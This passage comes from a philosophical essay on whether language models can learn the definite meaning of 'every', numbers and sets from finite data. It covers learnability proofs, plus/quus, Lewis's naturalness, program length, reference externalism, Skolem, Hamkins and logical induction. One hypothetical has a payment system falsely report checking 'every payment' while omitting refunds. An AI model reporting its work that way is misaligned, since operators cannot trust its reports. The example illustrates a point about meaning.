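Here μ(s | h) is the probability that the trained network gives to the string s under the hypothesis h, and μ₀ is the corresponding probability before training. Asher and colleagues call a network's probabilities non-degenerate if extending any string far enough lowers its probability by any chosen amount, or to 0. Language models calculate the probability of a string by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, so longer strings have lower probabilities. Asher and colleagues therefore conclude that language models are non-degenerate.

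Two results follow from these definitions:

- *Proposition 3.* A network with non-degenerate probabilities cannot effectively learn h∀ for infinite strings. Whatever α is, some string with only blue objects is long enough for its probability to fall below α, even though it belongs to h∀.
- *Proposition 4.* Nor can a network that starts by treating all hypotheses as equally likely and then updates on its data. After training on n objects, there are 2ᵐ ways to describe m further objects as blue or not blue. The data give no reason to prefer the continuation in which all of them are blue.

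They infer that each network also has some finite length beyond which it cannot learn h∀.

Asher and colleagues then extend the result using the Borel hierarchy, which classifies sets of infinite strings by complexity. The lowest level contains sets for which a finite part of each string always settles whether it belongs, such as "the third object is blue". "Some object is blue" and "every object is blue" are one level up, because a finite part can only confirm the first and only refute the second. "Infinitely many objects are blue" is higher still, because no finite part can confirm or refute it. Asher and colleagues argue that language models can learn only sets at the lowest level. They place the coherence of a conversation at the same level as "infinitely many", which would mean that language models cannot learn it.

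### Two objects are enough to fail

The experiments tested whether language models could tell if everything on a short list was blue, or another colour. BERT-large (2018) answered correctly for five single-colour lists of two objects each, and incorrectly for five mixed ones. RoBERTa-large (2019) was right about all nine single-colour lists, which had up to ten objects, but it recognised only 4 of 53 mixed lists, and none with five or more objects. In January 2023, ChatGPT said that everything on a shirt was blue, although the description gave no colour for fifteen of the hearts on it.

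These results are now dated, and they were weak support for the theory even when they were new. A network that answers "yes" to every question would score almost the same as BERT and RoBERTa. The theory predicts failure beyond some length, for reasons that involve infinite strings, but BERT failed with just two objects. The researchers describe their trials with ChatGPT as anecdotal.

### Where the proof goes wrong

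The proof of Proposition 3 confuses the probability of a string with the probability of a verdict on it. Suppose the strings also record whether each object is large or small, with both equally likely. A learner that understands "every" perfectly should give each all-blue string of ten objects a probability of 1/1,024, and each one of twenty objects less than one in a million. As the strings get longer, these probabilities fall below any fixed α because the number of possible all-blue strings keeps growing. The same learner, shown a string of any length and asked whether every object in it is blue, can still answer correctly with complete confidence. Asher and colleagues introduce their problem as one of judging strings, but their definition of effective learning uses the probabilities of the strings themselves.

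Their argument that language models are non-degenerate also has a gap, because probabilities can decrease forever without approaching 0. If the successive words have probabilities 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the string's probability approaches 1/2. In practice a language model's probabilities probably do approach 0 for long strings, but for the reason just given, that is weak evidence about its grasp of "every".

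Proposition 4 is broadly sound, but it describes a learner with no inductive bias, meaning no preference among rules that fit the data equally well. Such a learner can't generalise at all. It couldn't learn even "the third object is blue" if it had to consider every rule that fits its examples. Asher and colleagues avoid this problem in their positive result by restricting the learner to hypotheses at the bottom of the hierarchy, which is itself an inductive bias. They acknowledge that they don't know how well their claims hold under different assumptions about learning. Barman and colleagues restate the result for learners that give roughly equal probabilities to all cases outside the training distribution, which makes the assumption of no bias even more explicit.

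A very simple machine shows how much the right bias can achieve. It has two states, "yes" and "no", and correctly answers "Is every object blue?" for a list of any length. It starts in "yes", reads the list one object at a time, and moves permanently to "no" at the first object that isn't blue. Its state at the end of the list is the answer.

A learner could find this machine from very few examples if it considered only machines with two states. Write B for a blue object and N for one that isn't, and label all seven lists of at most two objects:

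| List | Every object blue? |
|---|---|
| (empty) | yes |
| B | yes |
| N | no |
| BB | yes |
| BN | no |
| NB | no |
| NN | no |

The empty list has the answer "yes", so the starting state means "yes". N has the answer "no", so reading N must lead to the other state, which means "no". B has the answer "yes", so reading B must lead back to the start. NB and NN both have the answer "no", so nothing leads out of the "no" state. This completes the machine, so seven examples have determined its answer for every finite list.

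A quus-like rival rule would check only the first 57 objects and ignore the rest. It fits the same seven examples and every other list of up to 57 objects, but a machine that implements it needs 59 states. Only the two-state limit excludes it. Real networks have no such limit, so whether they learn the smaller machine is a separate question, and one answer appeals to simplicity.

Neither the two-state machine nor a person can finish reading an infinite list, so neither can confirm by inspection that every object on it is blue. We know from a definition or a proof, without checking each number, that every natural number has a successor. The position of "every" in the Borel hierarchy measures how much of a list someone would have to inspect, which is a poor measure of whether they understand the word.

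### Later tests of "every"

The more recent experiments by Barman and colleagues test whether a language model can carry out the procedure. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, sequences of increasing length and asked, "Are all numbers in the sequence positive?" In one version, the prompt also described the two-state method: assume the answer is yes, scan from left to right and switch to no at the first counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. In another experiment, they trained networks to output the running answer after each item. Accuracy still collapsed, but at a greater length.

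These tests are better than those of 2023 because they vary the length and separate knowing the rule from applying it, but they cover few systems and none of the strongest current ones. Barman and colleagues also overinterpret the results when they say that the plus/quus problem predicts such a collapse. Kripke's argument applies equally to a network that fails at 21 digits, a network that never fails, and a person, so it can't help predict which of them will fail or where.

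Their results on addition fit a different explanation. They trained versions of one small network, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. The ordinary version got no sums of 23- or 24-digit numbers right. A version with extra labels showing which digits line up, but no instructions for adding or carrying, got 34% right. Both trained on the same range of sums, so the difference came from how the network represented the digits.

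## The view that simplicity, causes or a community's usage fix the meaning

Seven examples settled the answer to "Is every object blue?" for lists of any length, because the learner could choose only among machines with two states. Some philosophers think words acquire definite meanings in a similar way. They grant that no finite specification fixes a meaning by itself, but they think it can do so together with the simplicity of some meanings compared with others, the events that link words to things, or a community's usage.

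### Eligible meanings

Lewis adapted his own candidate for the further constraint on reference from a 1980 proposal by the philosopher G. H. Merrill. Most collections of things are arbitrary. Lewis's example is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to it, but it is a poor candidate for the meaning of a simple word. Pieces of gold, on the other hand, resemble one another in ways that don't depend on how anyone classifies them. Lewis calls such groupings more eligible to be meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, he explains degrees of eligibility by degrees of naturalness. (Some alignment researchers are looking for a mathematical counterpart, which they call natural latents.)

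Silver things, for example, form a more eligible class than metal things, and metal things a more eligible class than green things. Nelson Goodman's "grue" things form a less eligible class still. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Even this class is far more eligible than most classes, which have no pattern at all.

According to Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between giving its words eligible referents and making what people say true. He thought that the most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from physics. The chain for "cat" is long, but if "cat" referred to charged particles, almost everything we say about cats would be false, so cats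 are the better referent on balance.

This gives Lewis a reason to reject the exchange of Tibbles and Rex, which makes "is on" stand for a relation that matches being on something except when Tibbles or Rex is involved. Eligibility also counts against quus. Sud notes in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* that Lewis thought adding was a more natural activity than following the quus rule, and so a more eligible thing to intend.

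Philosophers disagree about how much of this Lewis meant as a general theory. Weatherson (2013), in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, treats "use plus naturalness" as a fallible rule of thumb. David Chalmers finds the idea interesting but sees little reason to believe its most radical versions, in which facts about the world fix what we mean largely independently of how we think.

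### The meaning of "there is"

By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, we can reinterpret "real number" so that it applies to only countably many of the real numbers and all our sentences keep their truth values. Followers of Lewis can reject this interpretation because the selection is arbitrary. But Sud reports that the philosopher Robert Williams avoids this objection by leaving "real number" with its usual meaning and shrinking only the range of "all" and "some". Every predicate then keeps its natural meaning. Lewis's followers could object that the smaller range is unnatural, but they would then have to apply naturalness to ranges as well as predicates.

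Sud's own argument leads to a similar conclusion. He treats "there is" as an operation that turns a property into a claim. For instance, it turns the property of being a cat into the claim that there is a cat. Our language surely cannot express every claim, just as English without any words for knowledge could not express the claim that someone knows that grass is green.

Let P be a claim we cannot express, and consider the property that yields P whatever object we apply it to. No phrase in our language expresses this property, because applying that phrase to an object would express P. Now suppose that "there is" works normally for every other property, but yields the claim that monkeys fly when applied to this one. Since none of our sentences can apply "there is" to this property, every sentence and predicate keeps its usual meaning, even though "there is" means something bizarre. Sud concludes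 that some meanings of logical words must also be more natural than others, which Theodore Sider had already argued on different grounds.

Defenders of second-order logic would welcome this conclusion. If it is more natural for "all sets" to cover every set than to cover only the sets in some Henkin model, then naturalness excludes the models that contain the nonstandard number c. It is less clear that naturalness would settle the continuum hypothesis. A single rule generates Gödel's constructible sets, so they are not an arbitrary selection, and it is hard to say whether "every set" or "every constructible set" is the more natural range. Lewis was not much concerned with such cases. He wanted to show that a theory can be wrong about more than the size of the world, and he asked who cares whether it can also be wrong about which infinite size the world has.

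### Program length

Computer scientists can compare the simplicity of two rules more exactly by comparing the lengths of the shortest programs for them. In the programming language Python, addition takes 3 characters, and one way of writing quus takes 25. A programmer could shorten the second program, but not to 3 characters. If a language were exactly like Python except that + stood for quus, we could still write addition by subtracting minus y, which is the same as adding y, but that program would be longer than the one for quus.

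| Language | Addition | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `x+y` | `x+y if max(x,y)<57 else 5` |
| Python with + changed to quus | `x--y` | `x+y` |

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a limit on how far two languages can disagree. Let A and B be languages in which we can program every computable function, and let L_A(f) and L_B(f) be the lengths of the shortest programs for a function f in each. The invariance theorem states that there is a number c, which depends on A and B but not on f, such that

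|L_A(f) − L_B(f)| ≤ c for every computable function f.

To prove it, we write an interpreter for B in A, meaning a program in A that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B-program for f gives an A-program for f that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

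Two languages must therefore agree on which of two rules is shorter when the lengths differ enough. If f is shorter than g by more than 2c in A, it is also shorter in B. A change of language can reverse smaller differences, as the table shows for addition and quus. For any rule, we can invent a language in which a single symbol stands for it.

Still, if the shortest rule that fits is preferred, a finite set of examples and a programming language can together determine the answer to every sum of natural numbers. Any one language has only finitely many programs up to a given length, so only finitely many rival rules are as short as addition or shorter. Each rival gives a wrong answer, or no answer, to some sum. If the training examples include one such sum for every rival, addition is the shortest rule that fits them. In the altered Python, the single example 68 + 57 = 125 eliminates quus.

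However, this depends heavily on the choice of language. For any number, however large, some language has a short symbol for a rule that departs from addition only above that number, and the examples would have to include a larger number to rule it out. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that fits some examples, because we cannot always tell whether a shorter candidate will ever stop.

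Lewis would answer that nature supplies the right language, since the natural properties are its basic vocabulary. A network's architecture and training procedure play a similar part by making some rules easier to learn than others, and researchers can measure this bias by experiment. A bias toward addition could explain why a network learned to add, but it would not show that the network's designers had addition in mind. Program length also cannot exclude nonstandard numbers, because someone whose word "number" covers the nonstandard number c can use the same program for adding as everyone else.

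### Preferences and mistakes

Operators may also want a machine to infer people's preferences from their behavior. People make mistakes, so the machine has to separate their preferences from their errors. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, that simplicity is not enough to separate the two.

They describe a person with two components. A reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and tries to infer both components from it.

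Suppose a woman loses at chess to her young nephew. She might have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Watching more games may seem the obvious remedy, so let us assume that we know exactly what she would do in every possible situation. Each of these pairs still produces all her behaviour:

- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward function that gives her 1 point for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else;
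- a planner that always does the worst thing possible by its reward function, with the same scores made negative;
- a planner that ignores its reward function and simply lists her behaviour, with a score of 0 for every outcome.

We can write down any of these pairs as the shortest program for her behaviour plus a short, fixed addition. No pair that produces her behaviour can be much shorter, because we can compute the behaviour from the pair. These absurd explanations are therefore within a constant of the shortest possible length. The explanation we would normally accept, for instance that she wants to win but overlooks attacks along the diagonals, is probably longer, because it also specifies that certain moves were mistakes, which is not part of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs further assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts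 as an error.

More examples can rule out quus, but they can't help here, because the observer already knows all the behaviour there could be. The problem is closer to that of the network whose sums go wrong after twenty digits, which we could describe as adding badly or as correctly computing something else. A machine could predict every choice the woman makes and still be wrong about whether she would like help with her chess. In practice, asking her would usually settle it, but only because we assume that people are mostly sincere and accurate about what they say they want, which is one of the further assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

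### Words with a history

Critics have argued that language models' words cannot refer to anything, because a system trained only on text has never seen or touched the things its words are supposed to stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the training text has a history that connects it to those things.

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence in a text message. He had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until he read a one-sentence article making this claim. Luke's message is about Peano, while the ants' tracks are not about anyone. The message is false, because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, so his beliefs can't make the name refer to Peano.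 In Mandelkern and Linzen's view, it refers to Peano because Luke got the name from other people, whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

This explanation comes from Kripke and Putnam, who also described how speakers rely on experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they still say something false when they call an elm a beech, because they use "beech" for whatever the experts call a beech.

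A language model trained on the article that Luke read would have much the same link to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think this makes it plausible that the model's word "Peano" refers to him, although they don't claim to have a decisive argument. Koch argues more confidently, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, that language models inherit reference from their training data even if they have no mental states. He applies this to names and to a larger class of words that he calls paradigm terms.

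In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag replied in 2025 that a word's history is not specific enough to determine what it refers to. All the water ever called "water" contained oxygen, so the word's history leads back to oxygen as well as to H₂O and cannot explain why the word refers to one and not the other. Deference to chemists helps only if we know which of their uses to follow. A chemist who asks for a glass of water doesn't expect pure H₂O, and even in the laboratory the required purity varies with the experiment. The community as a whole cannot solve the problem by deferring to itself. Ostertag adds that Kripke never relied on history alone, because he required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from.

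Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think this requirement is decisive. They quote Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name's history goes back to the emperor, but this person is not using it to talk about him. They also ask what "A bat is stuck in the window" could mean if nobody intends it to be about an animal or about sports equipment. In their view, a language model has no such intention, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers in both cases.

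This last claim is true only of the first stage of processing. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the later layers of a current language model replace the numbers for each word with others that depend on the surrounding text. The network can therefore represent the two uses of "bat" differently. Whether this amounts to an intention is still open, and depends as much on what an intention is as on how networks work.

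Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that history is only one source of reference. Networks trained on different languages arrange their words in similar patterns, and researchers have matched these patterns to produce bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples. He takes this as evidence that a network's internal structure can also connect its words to something beyond the text. He thinks names probably depend on their history, while colour words depend more on this structure.

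### "Every" and the numbers

Names and words for kinds of things are the easiest cases for a causal account. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, points out that Koch's argument omits words such as "every" and "not", which affect whether a sentence is true but don't obviously stand for anything. To cover these words too, Green proposes that a sentence has its usual meaning if it is produced in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. He could say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it is Swahili for "the dog barks", and the sentence would still have its Swahili meaning if he was sensitive to its grammar, for example by treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings, whether or not the models understand them. Grindrod also argues that words can be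 meaningful because they belong to an existing language, even when whatever produces them has no meaningful mental states.

If Green is right, a payment system that leaves out all the refunds and reports "I have checked every payment" has made a false report, not a true one in a private language where "every payment" excludes refunds. Green's view therefore gives the operator a standard by which the system has made an error, which the system's behaviour alone did not provide. But it does not ensure that the system will meet that standard, just as Luke's connection to Peano did not make his message true.

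The meaning of number words is harder to explain this way. We can trace Luke's use of "Peano" back through other speakers to a man. Tracing a language model's use of "seventeen" leads to people counting, calculating and teaching, but never to the number 17, because numbers don't cause anything. So the word's history can't be what first connected it to a number. A language model could still inherit the meaning of "natural number" from people if their word has a definite meaning for some other reason, such as their understanding of "finitely many".

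Deferring to experts can't make a word's meaning more definite than it is when the experts use it. "Elm" can have a more precise meaning than an ordinary speaker could explain, because botanists know the difference between elms and beeches. No such experts exist for "all sets of natural numbers", since even set theorists disagree about the continuum hypothesis. If nothing else makes the phrase definite when they use it, it will be no more definite when a language model trained on their papers uses it. Kripke's sceptic can also raise the same challenge about a whole community, which has only worked out finitely many sums.

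### What text alone can settle

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith studied what a learner could work out from text without any such link to the world. Their learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Text sometimes contains this information, as when programmers write assertions such as "2 + 3 == 5" to check that two expressions are equal.

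The learner must give each expression a representation and may ask as many questions as it needs. A second procedure, which may not ask questions, must then tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value. If this is possible, the learner can emulate the language.

Merrill and colleagues prove that one learner can emulate every language that is strongly transparent, which means that each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. The method is simple:

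1. List all the expressions in a fixed order.
2. To represent an expression such as "2 + 3", go down the list and ask about each entry until one has the same value. The search always ends, because "2 + 3" is itself on the list.
3. Use that entry as the representation. Two expressions then have the same value exactly when they have the same representation.

A language with variables or pronouns isn't strongly transparent, because the value of "n + 1" or "her payment" depends on the context. Merrill and colleagues show that for some classes of such languages, no program can carry out the task. In one such class, every language contains a symbol M, which stands for some natural number in most of them and for infinity in one. The learner can ask whether "n < M" is true, but only in a context that gives n a particular value. If M is infinite, "n < M" has the same value as "true" in every context.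 If the learner has asked about every n from 0 to 1,000,000 and the answer has always been yes, M could be infinite or it could be 1,000,001. However long the learner continues, it can't rule out every finite M.

This result is about a single learner that must work for the whole class of languages. If we already know the language, we can build the value of M into the program, which then needs no queries. People also write more than statements about which expressions are equal. A sentence such as "M is infinite", or a proof that M has no upper limit, would help a learner that already understood it.

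Even complete success would not determine what the words refer to, because the representations record only which expressions have the same value. If we swap Tibbles and Rex throughout a language's interpretation, any two expressions that had the same value still do, so the same representations emulate both interpretations perfectly.

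## The view that there is no further infinite meaning to fix

A network trained on set theorists' papers can miss the meaning of "all sets of natural numbers" only if the phrase had a definite meaning when they wrote it. Some logicians and philosophers think it did not. In their view, there is nothing for a finite specification to capture beyond the axioms, the proofs and the ways people use them. Some of them doubt only that talk about infinite sets has a definite meaning, while others extend the doubt to the natural numbers.

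### Doubts about sets but not numbers

Skolem concluded that set-theoretic notions are relative. Informal reasoning about sets had recently led to contradictions, so he turned to the axioms. Like many mathematicians of the period, he took axioms to define their own subject, so that a set is an object in some model of them. On this view, there is no intended universe apart from the models, and a set that is uncountable in one model can be countable in a larger one.

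We can exclude countable models with uncountably many axioms or with second-order logic. But we can see that either method works only if we already understand what an uncountable set is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ignacio Jané thinks Skolem's real point was that nobody has a rigorous way to introduce uncountable sets in the first place.

Skolem did not extend the doubt to arithmetic, which he called "clear, natural and not open to question". The nonstandard models of arithmetic he found in the 1930s make this exception harder to defend. If "uncountable" is relative because first-order axioms have unintended models, "finite" should be relative for the same reason, so anyone who doubts sets but not numbers needs a different argument.

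The logician Solomon Feferman regarded the statements of arithmetic as completely definite, but in *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?* (1997) he called the continuum hypothesis inherently vague. He described this as a gut feeling that rested on philosophy and on the history of failed attempts to settle the hypothesis. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay had shown that a large family of proposed axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sets exist, leaves it open. Silver (2008), in *CH and mathematics*, quotes Feferman's later remark that the hypothesis is independent of "all remotely plausible axioms" that extend ZFC.

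Feferman's philosophical reason, which Rathjen quotes, was that the concept of an arbitrary set is "vague or underdetermined", and that we cannot sharpen it without changing what it is about. For example, counting only Gödel's constructible sets would settle the continuum hypothesis, but an arbitrary set need not follow any rule. Peter Koellner replied that Feferman's case comes down to an intuition that the concept is not clear enough to be definite, and that "clear enough to be definite" is also vague. The reply is fair, although people who find the concept perfectly clear also rely on an intuition.

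Feferman proposed expressing the doubt in logic by using classical logic for statements about all members of a given set and intuitionistic logic for statements about all sets. Classical logic accepts "A or not A" for every statement A, while intuitionistic logic does not accept it as a general principle. He conjectured that a particular theory of this kind does not prove "the continuum hypothesis is true or it is not". The theory treats the real numbers as a set but does not assume that all their subsets form one, so it applies intuitionistic logic to the hypothesis.

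Rathjen (2014) proved the conjecture in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*. The proof shows that Feferman's doubt can be stated precisely and consistently, but it gives an opponent no reason to share it. Someone who thinks that the subsets of the real numbers form a definite totality can add an axiom to that effect, and the disputed sentence then follows. Rathjen later found many other statements with the same status in such theories, so the result does not show that the continuum hypothesis is special.

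### Many universes of sets

Hamkins (2011) argues in *The set-theoretic multiverse* that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that all these universes really exist. On his view, the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value in each universe, true in some and false in others, but the word "set" does not pick out a single universe.

Hamkins draws his evidence from the practice of set theory. Starting from any universe, set theorists can use forcing to reach a larger one where the hypothesis is true and another where it is false, which he compares to flicking a light switch. The new universes can keep all the very large sets of the old one, so axioms about such sets do not settle the hypothesis. He considers it settled already, because set theorists know in great detail where it holds and where it fails. He also predicts that they will not find the kind of new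 axiom they once hoped for, one that seems obviously true and settles the hypothesis. Because they have worked in universes with both answers, they would stop finding an axiom obvious once they saw that it ruled out one of those answers.

Hamkins's main example is an axiom that Chris Freiling proposed in 1986. Suppose a function f assigns a countable set of real numbers to each real number, and two darts thrown at the number line land at x and y. A dart has probability zero of hitting a given countable set, so y is almost certainly not in f(x). The order of the throws should not matter, so x is almost certainly not in f(y) either. Freiling's axiom is the weaker claim that, for every f, there is at least one pair x and y where y is not in f(x) and x is not in f(y).

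This modest axiom implies that the continuum hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, we can order the real numbers so that each has only countably many before it. Let f(x) be the set of x and all the numbers before it. Of any two numbers, one comes before the other and so belongs to the other's set, which contradicts the axiom.

Many mathematicians rejected the argument because it assumes that certain complicated sets of pairs have well-defined probabilities. Hamkins sees their reaction as support for his prediction. But they objected to a specific mathematical assumption, so their reaction is only weak evidence that every future axiom will fail.

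Hamkins extends the doubt to the natural numbers, asking why mathematicians are so confident that "1, 2, 3 and so on" describes a single structure. Dedekind's proof that the natural numbers are unique relies on a background notion of "all sets of natural numbers", and different models of ZFC can have different natural numbers and different arithmetic truths. The evidence from forcing does not support this doubt, because forcing never changes a universe's natural numbers. Hamkins predicts, but does not prove, that someone will eventually find an equally flexible method for altering models of arithmetic.

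*Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) objects that we can describe the multiverse only from the standpoint of one particular model. This is awkward for the view that the universes exist independently of the one we are working in.

### Arithmetic without "all" and "some"

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that everything we prove about uncountable sets is also true of some countable structure. The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor wanted a similar result for arithmetic, which seems to describe facts far beyond what any program can compute.

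"Program P stops" means that there is some step at which P stops. No program can answer all questions of this kind, but we can imagine an oracle, a device that gives the right answers. "P stops on every input" means that for every input there is some step at which P stops, and even an oracle for stopping could not settle all such claims. Each further alternation between "all" and "some" can raise the difficulty to a higher level. Sentences of arithmetic can alternate any number of times, so they appear to refer to facts at every level.

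Taylor argues that a much weaker oracle is enough for proof. It only has to solve the consistent guessing problem from the proof of Tennenbaum's theorem, which means guessing yes or no for every program and matching the program's answer if it gives one. Many different oracles meet this condition, because they can disagree about the programs that never stop.

Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, gives a proof of the claim in the title, which Andrew Drucker had proved earlier:

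1. Take a program that consults a guessing oracle, and suppose that it stops whichever guessing oracle it consults. Then a finite proof shows this, starting from axioms about the program's steps and the guesses that every such oracle must get right. A halting oracle can tell us whether a search for such a proof will succeed.
2. Now suppose that some method could turn any guessing oracle into a halting oracle. We could then rewrite every program that consults a halting oracle as one that consults a guessing oracle. By step 1, a halting oracle could tell us whether it stops.
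3. But a halting oracle cannot tell which programs with access to a halting oracle stop, for the same reason that no ordinary program can tell which ordinary programs stop. So there is no such method.

Taylor then takes any consistent first-order theory T whose axioms a program can list, and translates it into a propositional theory U. U contains only variables that are true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not", with no "all" or "some".

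Number the sentences of T as φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. Let M(i, j) be a program that adds φᵢ to T and searches for a proof or a disproof of φⱼ. It outputs yes if it finds a proof first, outputs no if it finds a disproof first, and runs forever if there is neither. U has a variable Q(i, j) for each pair (i, j), which stands for an oracle's guess about M(i, j). The axioms of U are Q(i, j) whenever M(i, j) outputs yes and ¬Q(i, j) whenever it outputs no. A program can list these axioms by running all the searches in parallel.

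The simplest translation would give each sentence of T its own variable and make that variable an axiom whenever T proves the sentence, but this would lose the logical relations between compound sentences and their parts. For example, if T neither proves nor refutes φ, it still proves "φ or not φ". But φ and its negation would have unrelated variables, and the new theory would not imply that at least one of them is true.

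Taylor avoids this by deciding the sentences in order and taking earlier verdicts into account. Write Q′(j) for the translation of φⱼ. Q′(0) is the guess about φ₀ from T alone. For the next sentence,

Q′(1) = (Q′(0) ∧ Q(a, 1)) ∨ (¬Q′(0) ∧ Q(b, 1))

where a is the number of the sentence φ₀ and b is the number of its negation. If the verdict on φ₀ was yes, we use the guess about φ₁ that assumes φ₀, and otherwise we use the guess that assumes its negation. The formula for φⱼ has to cover 2ʲ combinations of earlier verdicts, so it soon becomes gigantic, but a program can still write it out.

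The translation preserves the provability of every combination that uses only "and", "or" and "not". T proves the combination exactly when U proves the same combination of the translated sentences. There are two directions to check:

- *From T to U.* Any assignment of true and false that satisfies U's axioms is a set of consistent guesses. The verdicts Q′(0), Q′(1) and so on never contradict T or one another, so some model of T agrees with them all. A combination that T proves is true in every model of T, so its translation is true under every such assignment, and U proves it.
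- *From U to T.* If T does not prove a combination, it is false in some model of T. We can choose guesses that make the verdicts agree with this model, because T cannot refute anything that is true in one of its models. The translation is then false while U's axioms are true, so U does not prove it.

Suppose T is Peano arithmetic and φ₀ says that its axioms are consistent. If they are, the search for a proof or disproof of φ₀ never ends. U has no axiom about this guess, and an oracle may answer either way. Taylor concludes that we can read Peano arithmetic as describing high levels of uncomputability, but that this reading is "to some extent a projection", since the axioms do not even exclude nonstandard numbers.

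A commenter on her post disputed the conclusion, arguing that a program can carry out the whole translation and that a guessing oracle could just as well give verdicts on the sentences of T directly. The commenter therefore saw no special connection between the oracle and the move from T to U. Taylor replied that U describes an oracle rather than using one. The commenter conceded misunderstanding how she defined U, but noted that deciding whether a given formula is an axiom of U requires a halting oracle. Taylor answered that a program that can list the axioms is enough for checking proofs.

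The same commenter confirmed that guessing is easier than halting by citing the low basis theorem. According to this theorem, some guessing oracles are so weak that a halting oracle can determine whether any given program that uses them halts.

Such an oracle gives a verdict on every sentence of arithmetic, including every sentence of the form "program P stops". If all those verdicts were correct, the oracle would solve the halting problem, which it is too weak to do. So it wrongly classifies at least one program that runs forever as one that stops. U permits this error because Peano arithmetic cannot refute it. The translation therefore preserves what we can prove, but not the difference between true and false verdicts on everything else. The theorem does not settle whether that difference exists, which is the point in dispute.

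### What an ideal reasoner would believe

A reasoner that cannot prove or refute a sentence could still assign it a probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises it each day as more theorems appear. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

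A logical inductor never becomes certain that a sentence is false unless its theory refutes the sentence. *Logical Induction* explains this with a trader who starts with $1 and spends 50 cents on a share in the sentence when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell towards zero, the trader would keep collecting shares without risking more than the original dollar. The shares could never be proved worthless, so the possible profit would have no limit. The price must therefore stay above some positive amount in the long run.

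If Peano arithmetic is consistent, its axioms do not refute "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". A logical inductor that works from those axioms therefore gives this sentence a positive probability forever. Yet for each number, it becomes certain that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a generalisation should become certain of the generalisation, which the logical inductor fails to do here.

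The doubt remains because the criterion treats a profit as possible if it occurs in any world that the theory has not excluded, including worlds where only a nonstandard number codes the contradiction. Someone who could exclude nonstandard numbers would have no reason to count such worlds. If we give the inductor ZFC instead, which proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the same doubt arises about ZFC. A permanent probability between 0 and 1 could mean that there is a fact the reasoner can't reach, or that there is no fact, so the result does not favour either side.

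### A program that never halts

Suppose the machine that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will delete a backup if it succeeds. If the axioms are consistent, the backup is safe forever, but Peano arithmetic cannot settle whether it is. Still, it is hard to believe that there is no fact about whether a program will ever carry out a particular instruction.

There is also an argument that such a fact must exist. If the program ever deleted the backup, it would do so after finitely many steps, and those steps would give a proof in Peano arithmetic that it did. So if Peano arithmetic cannot settle whether the program deletes the backup, the program never does. By the same reasoning, if Peano arithmetic cannot settle whether a given program halts, that program never halts. It is therefore inconsistent to say that "this program never halts" is undecided and also that it has no truth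 value.

A defender can reply that safety does not depend on such cases. A machine carries out a limited number of steps, and an operator only needs to know that it won't delete the backup within, say, 10²⁰ steps. Peano arithmetic settles every claim with a fixed limit like this, and the answer is the same in all its models. Engineers often prove that something never happens, because one general argument is easier than checking every step. If Peano arithmetic proves such a claim, it holds for the ordinary numbers, even if "number" also covers other things. This reply answers the practical worry well, but it doesn't show that the claim that the machine will never delete the backup lacks a truth value.

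Skolem and Feferman do not need this reply, because they accept that arithmetic is definite. Someone who doubts this could instead question what "undecided" means, since calling a statement undecided is a claim about all possible proofs.

### When the doubt spreads to proof

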